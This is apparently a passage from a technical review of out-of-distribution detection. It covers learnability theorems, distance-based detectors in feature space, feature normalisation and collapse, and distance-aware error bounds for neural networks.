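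Another theorem in the paper uses a bounded input space without a gap and assumes that the training distribution is one of finitely many candidates. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single rule is nearly the best available both on familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that could accompany that candidate. The paper justifies the assumption by noting that researchers have only finitely many datasets. But each dataset is a sample from a distribution, and having finitely many samples doesn't provide a finite list of distributions that is sure to include the one behind the next dataset.

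### Disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri drop the restriction to a fixed set of rules, so the learner can output any rule. The table gives their results for inputs in n-dimensional Euclidean space, with n at least 2. "Bounded" means the diameter of the training support is below a number R that the learner knows.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable if bounded? |
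|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No | No |
| Supports more than a known τ apart | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disjoint supports, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disjoint supports, and the training support is convex | No | No | No |
| The same, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | No | No |

A construction on the real line explains the first row. The first training distribution is uniform on [0, 1]. For any point y in the interval, a second training distribution is made by cutting out a piece of length η around y and moving its probability to the point 3. The OOD distribution produces only y, so its support is disjoint from that of the second training distribution. But with η = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 training samples, there is a 99.9% chance that the samples look exactly as they would without the cut.

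The learner therefore has to treat y almost the same way in both cases. Let λ be its largest expected risk on any pair. When y is the only OOD input, accepting it costs α, so the learner can accept it with a probability of at most about λ/α. This holds for every y, so when the training distribution really is uniform on [0, 1], the learner accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval on average. The familiar inputs it rejects then cost at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which can't exceed λ. Rearranging gives

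$$\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

With α = 1/2, the learner's expected risk is therefore at least 1/4 for some pair. The learner can't avoid this by choosing when to stop sampling, because η can be made small enough for any number of samples it is likely to draw. Bounding the input space doesn't help either, since all these distributions fit into the compact interval [0, 3].

The construction also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification and always contains a rule that is nearly the best for both kinds of input. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample needs only rules that accept all of [0, 1] except one point, a set with a VC dimension of 1.

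### Accepting everything near a sample

If the supports are more than τ apart, there is a simple learner. It accepts an input x exactly when

$$d(x,S) \le \tau$$

The accepted region consists of balls of radius τ around the samples. Every sample lies in the training support, so no OOD input can be inside a ball. The only possible errors are rejections of familiar inputs more than τ from every sample, and no such inputs exist once the covering radius of S over the training support is at most τ.

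This works non-uniformly even if the training support is unbounded, because nearly all of the probability lies in some bounded region, which the learner can find from the data. With ε = δ = 0.05, it draws 148 samples and takes the smallest ball centered on the first sample that contains all the others. With probability at least 97.5%, this ball contains at least 97.5% of the training distribution. The learner then draws enough samples to cover the ball. A wider distribution gives a larger ball, which requires more samples.

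Uniform learnability fails here because distributions can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose someone claims that N samples are always enough. Mark 3N places on the line, each 2τ from the next. Choose 2N of them at random as equally likely familiar inputs and make the other N the OOD inputs. The N samples reveal at most half of the familiar places, and nothing distinguishes the remaining ones from the OOD places. Garov and Chaudhuri show that some choice of places gives the learner an expected risk of at least

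$$\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)$$

or 1/4 for α = 1/2. An infinite line has room for 3N such places whatever N is. The interval [0, 1] has room for only ten places more than 0.1 apart, so there the argument breaks down once N exceeds three.

### How many samples does a bounded support require?

If the training support has a diameter below R, a ball of radius R around any of its points contains all of it. Divide the space around that point into cubes with side τ/√n. The diagonal of each cube is then τ, so a single sample in a cube makes the learner accept the whole cube. Up to rounding, the number of cubes M is at most

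$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^n$$

The learner can afford to miss any cube with a probability below ε/M, because all such cubes together have a probability below ε. N samples miss a given cube of higher probability with a chance of at most (1 − ε/M)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN/M). Adding this up over at most M cubes gives Me^(−εN/M), which is no more than δ if

$$N \ge \frac{M}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

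(Garov and Chaudhuri's paper has ε in place of δ inside the logarithm, but the argument requires δ.) The bound depends only on τ, R, n, ε and δ, so it holds for every pair in the collection. The input space can be unbounded because the learner rejects anything far from its samples. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore make a weaker assumption than the earlier result, which required a compact input space.

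The next table gives the sample sizes needed when the training support lies in a unit cube, with τ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Dimensions | Cells along each side | Cells in total | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 18 | 5,832 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |

For images with 3,072 values, the same τ gives about 10⁸⁴³⁰ cells, which is more than the number of different images that can be stored at this size. The count is so large because covering numbers grow with dimension.

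A better learner couldn't avoid this problem for every distribution. In the box for CIFAR-10-sized images, two random corners differ in 768 or fewer of their 3,072 values with probability at most e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷, by Hoeffding's inequality. There is therefore a set of 10⁸³ corners in which every two are more than √768, or about 27.7, apart. If these corners replace the places on the line, every learner with at most 10⁸² samples has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on some pair (for α = 1/2), even though the gap between the supports is half the diameter of the box.

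In that worst case, the training distribution is spread over an enormous number of images that look like coloured static. Real data may be much easier, because only cells that overlap the training support matter. If all familiar images lay on a flat square with side 1 somewhere in the box, 225 cells would cover them for τ = 0.1, and 38,000 samples would be enough. The learner wouldn't need to know where the square is.

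The proof depends on the number of cells, which boundedness limits only in some spaces. In Euclidean space, finitely many cells of diameter τ cover any bounded set. A space that can be covered this way for every τ > 0 is called totally bounded, and every compact space is totally bounded. But the integers with the 0-1 metric are bounded and not totally bounded, because for τ = 0.5 each integer needs its own cell. Any disjoint supports are then more than τ apart, and the argument with 3N places still rules out uniform learnability. So replacing an unbounded metric with a bounded one doesn't make detection easier.

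### Smooth densities and convex supports

A limit on how fast a density can change can replace the gap. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$$

for all x and y. Suppose that the OOD distribution has such a density. If the supports are disjoint, its density is zero at every training sample and can only grow slowly from there. On the interval [0, 1] with γ = 1, a cell of width w that contains a sample has an OOD density of at most Cw, and so an OOD probability of at most Cw². There are 1/w cells, so accepting all cells with samples lets in OOD inputs with a total probability of at most Cw. For C = 100, a width of 0.0005 keeps this below 5%. That makes 2,000 cells, for which about 424,000 samples are enough.

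If the training distribution has the smooth density instead, that density must fall toward zero near the OOD support. The learner can then divide the space into cells and accept only those that contain enough samples. In both cases, the learner has to know C and γ in advance, and uniform learnability again requires a bound on the training support.

Garov and Chaudhuri say that many standard distributions have Hölder continuous densities, and give the Gaussian, beta and exponential distributions as examples. But the support of a Gaussian is the whole space, so no OOD distribution can have a support disjoint from it, and the density of an exponential distribution is discontinuous at zero.

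Fang and colleagues limit the density in a different way. They mix the training and OOD distributions in equal parts and require the density of the mixture to lie between 1/b and b, relative to some measure that gives the input space a finite total size. If some rule in the set also has zero risk and the set isn't too complex, detection is learnable. The box [0, 1]ᵈ has volume 1, so volume can serve as the measure. The lower limit then requires the two distributions together to fill the whole box, but two collections of photographs leave nearly all of it empty.

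Assuming that the training support is convex helps less. The convex hull of the samples then lies inside the support, so a learner can safely accept any point in the hull. In one dimension, a single sample size is enough for the hull to capture nearly all familiar inputs, whatever the distribution. In two dimensions, nearly all of the probability can be spread along the edge of a disc, and the hull of any finite sample then misses almost all familiar inputs. If the distribution must have a density, the edge itself has zero probability, and the hull captures nearly all familiar inputs once the sample is large enough. But the probability can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the edge, so no single sample size works for every distribution, even though the disc is bounded.

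### Texts are always separated

Two different texts of equal length differ in at least one position, so their Hamming distance is at least 1. Any two disjoint supports are therefore more than 0.9 apart, and the theorem for separated supports applies with τ = 0.9 without further assumptions about the data. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so detection is even uniformly learnable.

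However, a ball of radius 0.9 around a text contains only the text itself, so the learner merely memorises its training set and rejects every other text. If the training distribution produces 10²⁰ different texts with equal probability, then after 10¹³ samples the learner accepts at most one in ten million new texts from it. To accept 95% of them, it would need about 3 × 10²⁰ samples. The general bound is even worse, because every text is its own cell, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

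The same thing happens in any finite input space, whatever the metric, because a finite space has a smallest positive distance. This is why the criterion for fully connected networks doesn't involve distance.

A larger τ would make the learner generalise, but it requires a real assumption about unfamiliar texts, and even a fairly large τ may not be enough. The overlap counts by Merrill and colleagues imply that each 1,000-token document in their sample of human writing was at least 14 edits from every text in the Pile. A learner using edit distance with τ = 13 and the whole Pile as its samples would reject all of those documents.

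### Is a gap plausible?

Garov and Chaudhuri argue that inputs with different labels or styles are generally separated, either directly or in the feature space of a suitably trained network. They say that many practical detectors rely on this separation and that it holds for popular benchmarks such as ImageNet paired with ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both label and style.

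The theorems need a gap between the supports, which include every image that either source could produce. Benchmarks are weak evidence of such a gap, because any two finite datasets with no image in common have a positive gap between them. Raw pixel distances also give little reason to expect one. One CIFAR-10 test image is at least 13.7 from the training set, so a learner needs a τ of at least 13.7 to accept it. But nearly 14 million of the Tiny Images lie within 7.84 of some test image. Some of them show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, but probably not all.

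The learner also has to know τ, which it can't determine from the training data because τ depends on a distribution it never sees. If the chosen τ is too large, some balls may contain OOD inputs, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to reject them all. If it is too small, the learner moves towards memorisation.

*GradPCA* redefines the task by taking the training distribution to be the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly, and treating any input outside its support as OOD. An input from a new source therefore counts as in-distribution if it falls inside the support. This definition fits the practical aim of finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail, but it only makes the supports disjoint, which is not enough by Garov and Chaudhuri's first result.

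Learnability means that a suitable learner, given enough samples, will have a low average error on every pair in the collection. It doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network is such a learner, or that any individual unfamiliar input will be rejected. The impossibility theorems show only that each learner fails on some pair, which may be nothing like photographs of animals and house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their positive results don't explain why detectors work on so many benchmarks. They suspect that analyzing average cases, instead of the worst pair in a collection, would come closer to an explanation.

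## Do detectors that measure distance inside a network inherit these limits?

Like Garov and Chaudhuri's learner, many practical detectors accept an input if it is close enough to the training examples. But these detectors measure distance in feature space, where a few hundred or a few thousand numbers replace the pixels. These distances often have an upper limit even if the input space has none, but this rarely stops the detectors from working. Training is a bigger problem, because it shapes the features and so determines which inputs end up far apart.

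### How a detector turns features into a score

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method these detectors share. The detector runs the training inputs through the network and stores their feature vectors in a "feature bank". It then compares each new input's feature vector with the bank and rejects the input if the difference exceeds a threshold, usually set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

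The nearest-neighbour detector of *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) works in three steps:

1. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new input's vector to every vector in the bank.
3. Sort these distances and use the k-th smallest as the score.

For k = 1, the score is the distance to the training set, measured between normalised features instead of inputs. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual training example.

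The Mahalanobis detector instead compares an input with the average features of each class. Write φ(x) for the feature vector of x, μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes. The score is

$$\min_c\ (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The score is a squared distance, so moving a feature vector one unit away from the class mean adds 0.25 in the first direction and 100 in the second. Even a training example can have a high score if it is unusual for its class.

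### Unit-length features are at most 2 apart

For two vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta \le 4$$

Two feature vectors scaled to length 1 are at most 2 apart, and they reach that distance only if they point in opposite directions. If the features can't be negative, as right after a ReLU layer, the angle between the vectors is at most 90 degrees and the limit drops to √2. These limits apply to the nearest-neighbour score for every possible input, including inputs with pixel values in the millions.

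An input can have a score of zero even when it is extremely far from the training set in pixel space. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying an input by a million multiplies its features by a million, and step 1 removes this factor. A scaled training image therefore gets the same score as the original, which is zero for k = 1. With constant terms, multiplying an input by a large enough t gives features of the form tv + a, where v and a are fixed vectors. If v is not zero, the direction of the features approaches that of v as t grows, and the score levels off. Scaling also tends to drive the network's confidence to 1, so neither the score nor the confidence would reliably flag the image.

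The Mahalanobis score of unit-length features is bounded too. The class means have length at most 1, so every feature vector is within a distance of 2 of each mean, and the score is at most 4/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ. If the features have a variance of 10⁻⁶ in some direction, this limit is at least four million.

### Does normalising the features harm detection?

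*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the Mahalanobis detector with and without scaling the features to unit length on 44 networks trained on ImageNet. The features were scaled only when computing the score, so the networks were unchanged. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

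| Network | Original features | Unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B with "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of all 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |

On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images from which people had removed stray ImageNet objects, the average improvement was larger, at 10.9 percentage points.

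The detector implicitly assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from such a distribution all have nearly the same length, another case of concentration of measure. Müller and Hein found that the 1,024-entry feature vectors of SwinV2-B varied in length much more than this, both between and within classes. Scores rose with vector length, whether or not the image was familiar. When they lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, the detector caught more of those images, and when they shortened the vectors, it caught fewer.

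This also explains why the detector missed some very simple images. Black or single-coloured images often activate a network weakly and so produce short feature vectors. Each of 17 tests used noise or other synthetic images, and the detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of them. With the original features, the detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three networks, but it failed none on any of them with unit-length features.

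Normalising made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. Two of them were vision transformers trained with augreg, a combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Before normalising, the feature lengths in these two networks already varied about as little as the Gaussian assumption implies.

A detector usually improved when it discarded the feature length, the only part of a feature vector that can grow without limit. This is strong evidence that good detection doesn't require unbounded distances. Normalising the features helps because it changes how the detector ranks inputs, not because it limits the distances. The compressed metric d/(1 + d) also has an upper limit, but it preserves the ranking and so leaves a detector's performance unchanged.

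Liu and colleagues instead limit the stored training features. They found that some of these features lie far from the rest and can be closer to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Their method moves each extreme coordinate in the feature bank to a boundary set by a percentile of the training data. It doesn't change the features of new inputs, so distances to the bank can still be arbitrarily large.

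### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Normalisation can't help if the network has already mapped a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same features. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) defines feature collapse as mapping distinct inputs to similar features. The opposite fault is over-sensitivity, where a small change in the input causes a disproportionately large change in the features.

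A bi-Lipschitz feature map φ keeps the distance from φ(x) to φ(y) between c and C times d(x, y), for some positive constants c and C. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound limits over-sensitivity.

The best-known design based on this condition is SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020. It limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. In a network with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, this can also provide the lower bound. If g changes distances by a factor of at most a, with a below 1, the triangle inequality gives

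$$(1-a)\|x-y\| \le \|(x+g(x))-(y+g(y))\| \le (1+a)\|x-y\|$$

These factors multiply from layer to layer. With a = 0.5 and ten layers, inputs that are one unit apart can have features anywhere from 0.001 to 58 units apart. The network is bi-Lipschitz, but its feature distances could still rank inputs very differently than input-space distances do.

SNGP's last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as an input becomes less similar to the training examples. The uncertainty has a limit even if the features don't. With one noise-free training example at feature distance r, and a similarity that fades over a width ℓ, the variance is a fraction

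$$1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

of its maximum. This fraction is 63% at r = ℓ and 99.99% at r = 3ℓ, so the variance can hardly distinguish an input three widths away from one 300 widths away.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) adds that SNGP's approximation of the Gaussian process may make the uncertainty shrink to zero as the training data grows. It also reports that SNGP undergoes feature collapse on large datasets.

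### Bounded features cannot preserve unbounded distances

Suppose no feature vector is longer than B. Any two feature vectors are then at most 2B apart, so the lower bound implies

$$c\,d(x,y) \le 2B, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d(x,y) \le \frac{2B}{c}$$

for every pair of inputs. This is impossible if the input space is unbounded. A designer who wants features of limited length on an unbounded space has to give up the lower bound, and the distance between features then can't keep growing with the distance between inputs.

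The argument applies to unit-length features, to features taken directly from layer normalisation, and to the transformers that Du and colleagues analysed. The internal vectors of those transformers stay in the same compact set for texts of every length, but edit distance has no upper limit, so no positive c works for all pairs of texts.

The box of valid images has a diameter of about 55.4 for images of CIFAR-10's size. Within that box, this argument does not rule out unit-length features that satisfy the lower bound, provided c is at most 2/55.4, or about 0.036.

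But many networks have fewer features than pixels, and this causes a second conflict, even in a bounded space. Suppose a network turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10-sized image into 512 features. Any two different stored images are at least 1/255 apart, so the lower bound keeps their features at least c/255 apart. The upper bound keeps all the features within C√3072 of those of any one image. There is only so much room for separate points in 512 dimensions, and comparing volumes gives

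$$256^{3072} \le \left(1+510\sqrt{3072}\,\frac{C}{c}\right)^{512}$$

The ratio C/c must therefore be at least about 10¹⁰. This means the bounds for a map that keeps all these images apart must allow it to stretch the distance between one pair of images ten billion times as much as the distance between another. More brightness levels would require an even larger ratio, and no finite ratio is enough for the continuous box.

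If photographs have a low intrinsic dimension, a network could still preserve the distances between them. Unfamiliar inputs may not belong to the set on which the network preserves distances, however, which would limit its use for detection.

### When training discards the relevant differences

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained only on images from one visual context, such as satellite images or tissue samples. The features that distinguish satellite images from other pictures are the same for every class, so they don't help the classifier, and training tends to suppress them. Most of the remaining variation lies in the directions that separate the classes, and K classes have at most K − 1 such directions.

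Their distance-failure theorem splits each feature vector into a part within these main directions and a part outside them. Suppose that the squared length of the outside part averages at most β², for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and let ε measure how much the two kinds of input differ within the main directions. The theorem bounds the gap between the distributions of their nearest-neighbour scores by

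$$\varepsilon + 4\beta^2$$

The gap is the average amount the scores would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The second term comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Ignoring the outside parts changes the squared distance between two feature vectors by the squared length of the difference between those parts, which is at most 4β² on average.

A small gap doesn't prove that detection fails. Suppose all familiar inputs have identical features, and the unfamiliar ones differ from them by β in one outside direction. The squared distance to the feature bank is then 0 for familiar inputs and β² for unfamiliar ones. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly, however small the gap is. To judge whether β² is small, we have to compare it with the spread of the familiar scores. The example also shows that the formula suits squared distances, because for plain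 distances the gap is β, which exceeds 4β² if β is below 1/4. Yang, Kar and colleagues call their bounds diagnostic and don't claim that they are tight.

The Mahalanobis detector can still have this problem, even though it gives more weight to directions with little variance. In practice, people often add a constant λ to every variance to keep the calculation stable. If a direction has a variance of 10⁻⁶ and λ is 0.01, the detector divides by about 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁶, and the direction loses almost all its extra weight.

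The experiments are better evidence of failure than the theorem is. On eight collections of this kind, standard detectors could accept more than half of the unfamiliar images, even when those images came from entirely different domains. In six of the collections, the "effective rank" of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, roughly the number of directions they use, was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. In 38 of 40 training runs, unfamiliar images still had more energy outside the main directions than familiar ones. So the features retained some relevant information, but the detectors used it poorly.

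As a remedy, Yang, Kar and colleagues trained each network to reproduce some features of DINOv2, a model trained on much more varied images, after removing the directions that separate the classes. This lowered the share of images from other domains that the detector accepted by an average of 12.87 percentage points with nearest neighbours and 11.61 with Mahalanobis distance.

### What counts as far depends on the features

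DINOv2's features show how much the choice of representation can matter. A detector using them accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of same-domain images from a class left out of training. In these features, a photograph may be clearly far from a collection of tissue samples even when an unfamiliar type of tissue is not.

Even the labels "near" and "far" on benchmark datasets can depend on a network. *RankOOD* classed SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, as far-OOD when the training data was CIFAR-10. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead sorted datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distances in CLIP's feature space, which put SVHN in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and the far group for TinyImageNet.

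The researchers then compared detectors across convolutional networks and vision transformers, several training methods and four training datasets. On convolutional networks, detectors based on the gap between class scores did best for near-OOD images, while some detectors based on feature geometry were more competitive on less familiar images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how badly a limited set of feature directions reconstructs an input's features.

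Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether the geometry of a trained network predicts which detectors suit it. They summarised the geometry in eight numbers, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. A predictor trained on one convolutional design, VGG-13, used these numbers to recommend a shortlist of detectors for another, ResNet-18, without using any unfamiliar images for that network. On average, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison somewhat favours the shortlist, because the user still has to pick the right detector from it. Still, the result suggests that no single feature distance is best for every network.

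Probability density, another common measure of how typical an input is, also depends on how we describe the inputs. If y = g(x) is an invertible, smooth change of coordinates on a line, the density becomes

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

Suppose that pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, so that no value is more typical than another. If we switch to log-odds, the density at a pixel value p becomes p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.0099 for p = 0.99, so the second value now looks about 25 times less typical, although the pixels haven't changed. With several coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces the single derivative, and a change of coordinates can still change which points look typical. Le Lan and Dinh made this objection to density-based detectors in 2020, and it applies even to a perfect density model.

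Some comparisons are unaffected by such changes. The density of familiar inputs and the density of unfamiliar ones change by the same factor, so their ratio, which Meinke and Hein's combined prediction effectively uses, stays the same. The Mahalanobis score, without the added constant λ, doesn't change if we multiply all feature vectors by an invertible matrix. But normalising the vectors to unit length isn't such a multiplication, so it can change the order of the scores.

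### Error bounds that grow with input distance

Instead of relying on features, one can limit a network's error using distances between the inputs themselves. This requires an assumption about how fast the true answer can change. Suppose the true function f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the network's prediction by at most M. If s is the nearest training input to x, the triangle inequality gives

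$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le |f(s)-\hat f(s)| + (L+M)\,d(x,S)$$

where f̂ is the prediction. If L = M = 1 and the error at s is 0.01, the error at a distance of 0.2 is at most 0.41.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh build a network with a more detailed computable bound of this kind. Each input coordinate goes through its own small network with a controlled rate of change. The full network adds up the results and passes them through splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The knots come from training examples, and the bound grows with distance from them. In an earlier version of the method, DAREK, the true error exceeded the bound in up to 8.2% of cases, and the new version eliminated these violations. In a control experiment with several moving agents, the new version reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

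The guaranteed bound may fail if L is too low. A finite set of examples can't establish L, because the true function might change abruptly between them.

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) shows that DAREK's uncertainty can grow with distance in each coordinate separately without doing so in the whole input space. DAREK adds up one error term per coordinate, and each term falls to zero at that coordinate's knots. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the sum is therefore also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there is no data. In 100 dimensions, 15 knots produce 15¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁷, points where the sum is zero, and only 15 of them are actual knots.

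For a given training set, these fictitious knots can be only a limited distance from the training inputs, although the paper describes them as potentially arbitrarily far away. Each of their coordinates comes from a training example, so they lie in the smallest box that contains the training data and can be no farther from that data than the length of the box's diagonal. The distance can become large only if the data is widely spread or has many dimensions.

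The proposed repair, called drainage, uses the larger of the original bound and a term proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot, except in a small box around each real knot. The table gives the share of test points where uncertainty increases in the direction away from the nearest real knot. The first task is to approximate a wave-like function of two variables, and the second is to locate faces from 100 numbers per image.

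| Method | 2 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| DAREK, two layers | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| DAREK, one layer, repaired | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| DAREK, two layers, repaired | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian process | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Ensembles of spline networks | 44.9–52.7% | 50.2–52.1% |

Even before the repair, DAREK did better in 100 dimensions than in two, although nearly all of its apparent knots in 100 dimensions were fictitious. A possible reason is that randomly chosen test points rarely fall near a fictitious knot.

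This test checks only the direction in which uncertainty changes. A method that ignored the network and reported the distance to the nearest real knot would score 100%. High scores therefore don't show that the reported uncertainty matches the actual error. The repair also adds distance from outside the network, so it doesn't show that the network's own features preserve distance.

### Far from the data but answerable

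A large distance doesn't always mean that the training data leaves the answer open. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, constructed an example with the function

$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2+y^2)$$

One experiment trained networks to predict a function from 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested them on points between 2.2 and 4 units from it. The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. Someone who knows this can work out the answer for 56.3% of the test points, because those points match a part of the cycle that the training data covers. The other 43.7% fall in a part it doesn't cover.

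The answerable queries were on average farther from the nearest training point (1.16) than the unanswerable ones (0.82). A distance detector would therefore tend to reject answerable queries first. Using distance to predict which queries are unanswerable gives an AUROC of 31%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

This order depends partly on where the queries lie. Unanswerable and answerable bands alternate outwards from the training data, starting with an unanswerable band from 2.2 to about 2.70. If the queries ran only from 2.70 to 3.68, they would cover one answerable band followed by one unanswerable band, with mean distances of about 0.83 and 1.31, so distance would rank them correctly. The example therefore shows only that distance contains no information about the periodic law, not that it is generally misleading about answerability.

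The networks hadn't learned the law either. Six of them, averaged together, had an error of 4.43 on the answerable queries and 4.21 on the others, although the true values always lie between −1 and 1. For someone using these networks, a detector would have been right to reject every query in both groups. Rejecting the answerable queries was a mistake only compared with a model that had learned the law. Rocha and colleagues found such a model by searching through formulas, and it answered those queries almost exactly. Without the sine function, the search returned a wrong formula.

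The training data also covers only 61% of one cycle, so it can't prove that the function is periodic. Other functions match the periodic function at every training point and differ from it everywhere else. Rocha and colleagues point out that what the data determines depends on which hypotheses one allows.

If no law is known for the true function, distance from the training set can be the right measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose we know only that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and equals v at every point in the training set S. Then v + L·d(x, S) and v − L·d(x, S), where d(x, S) is the distance from x to S, both fit the data and respect the limit. The possible values at x therefore span a range of exactly 2L·d(x, S).

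In the sine example, the function's value changes by at most 8 per unit of distance within the region of the queries. Someone who knows this and knows that the value stays between −1 and 1, but doesn't know the law, cannot rule out any value in that range at a point more than 0.25 from every training example. The mean distances of the two groups, 0.82 and 1.16, are both greater than 0.25, so the data would not help this person narrow down the answer at those distances.
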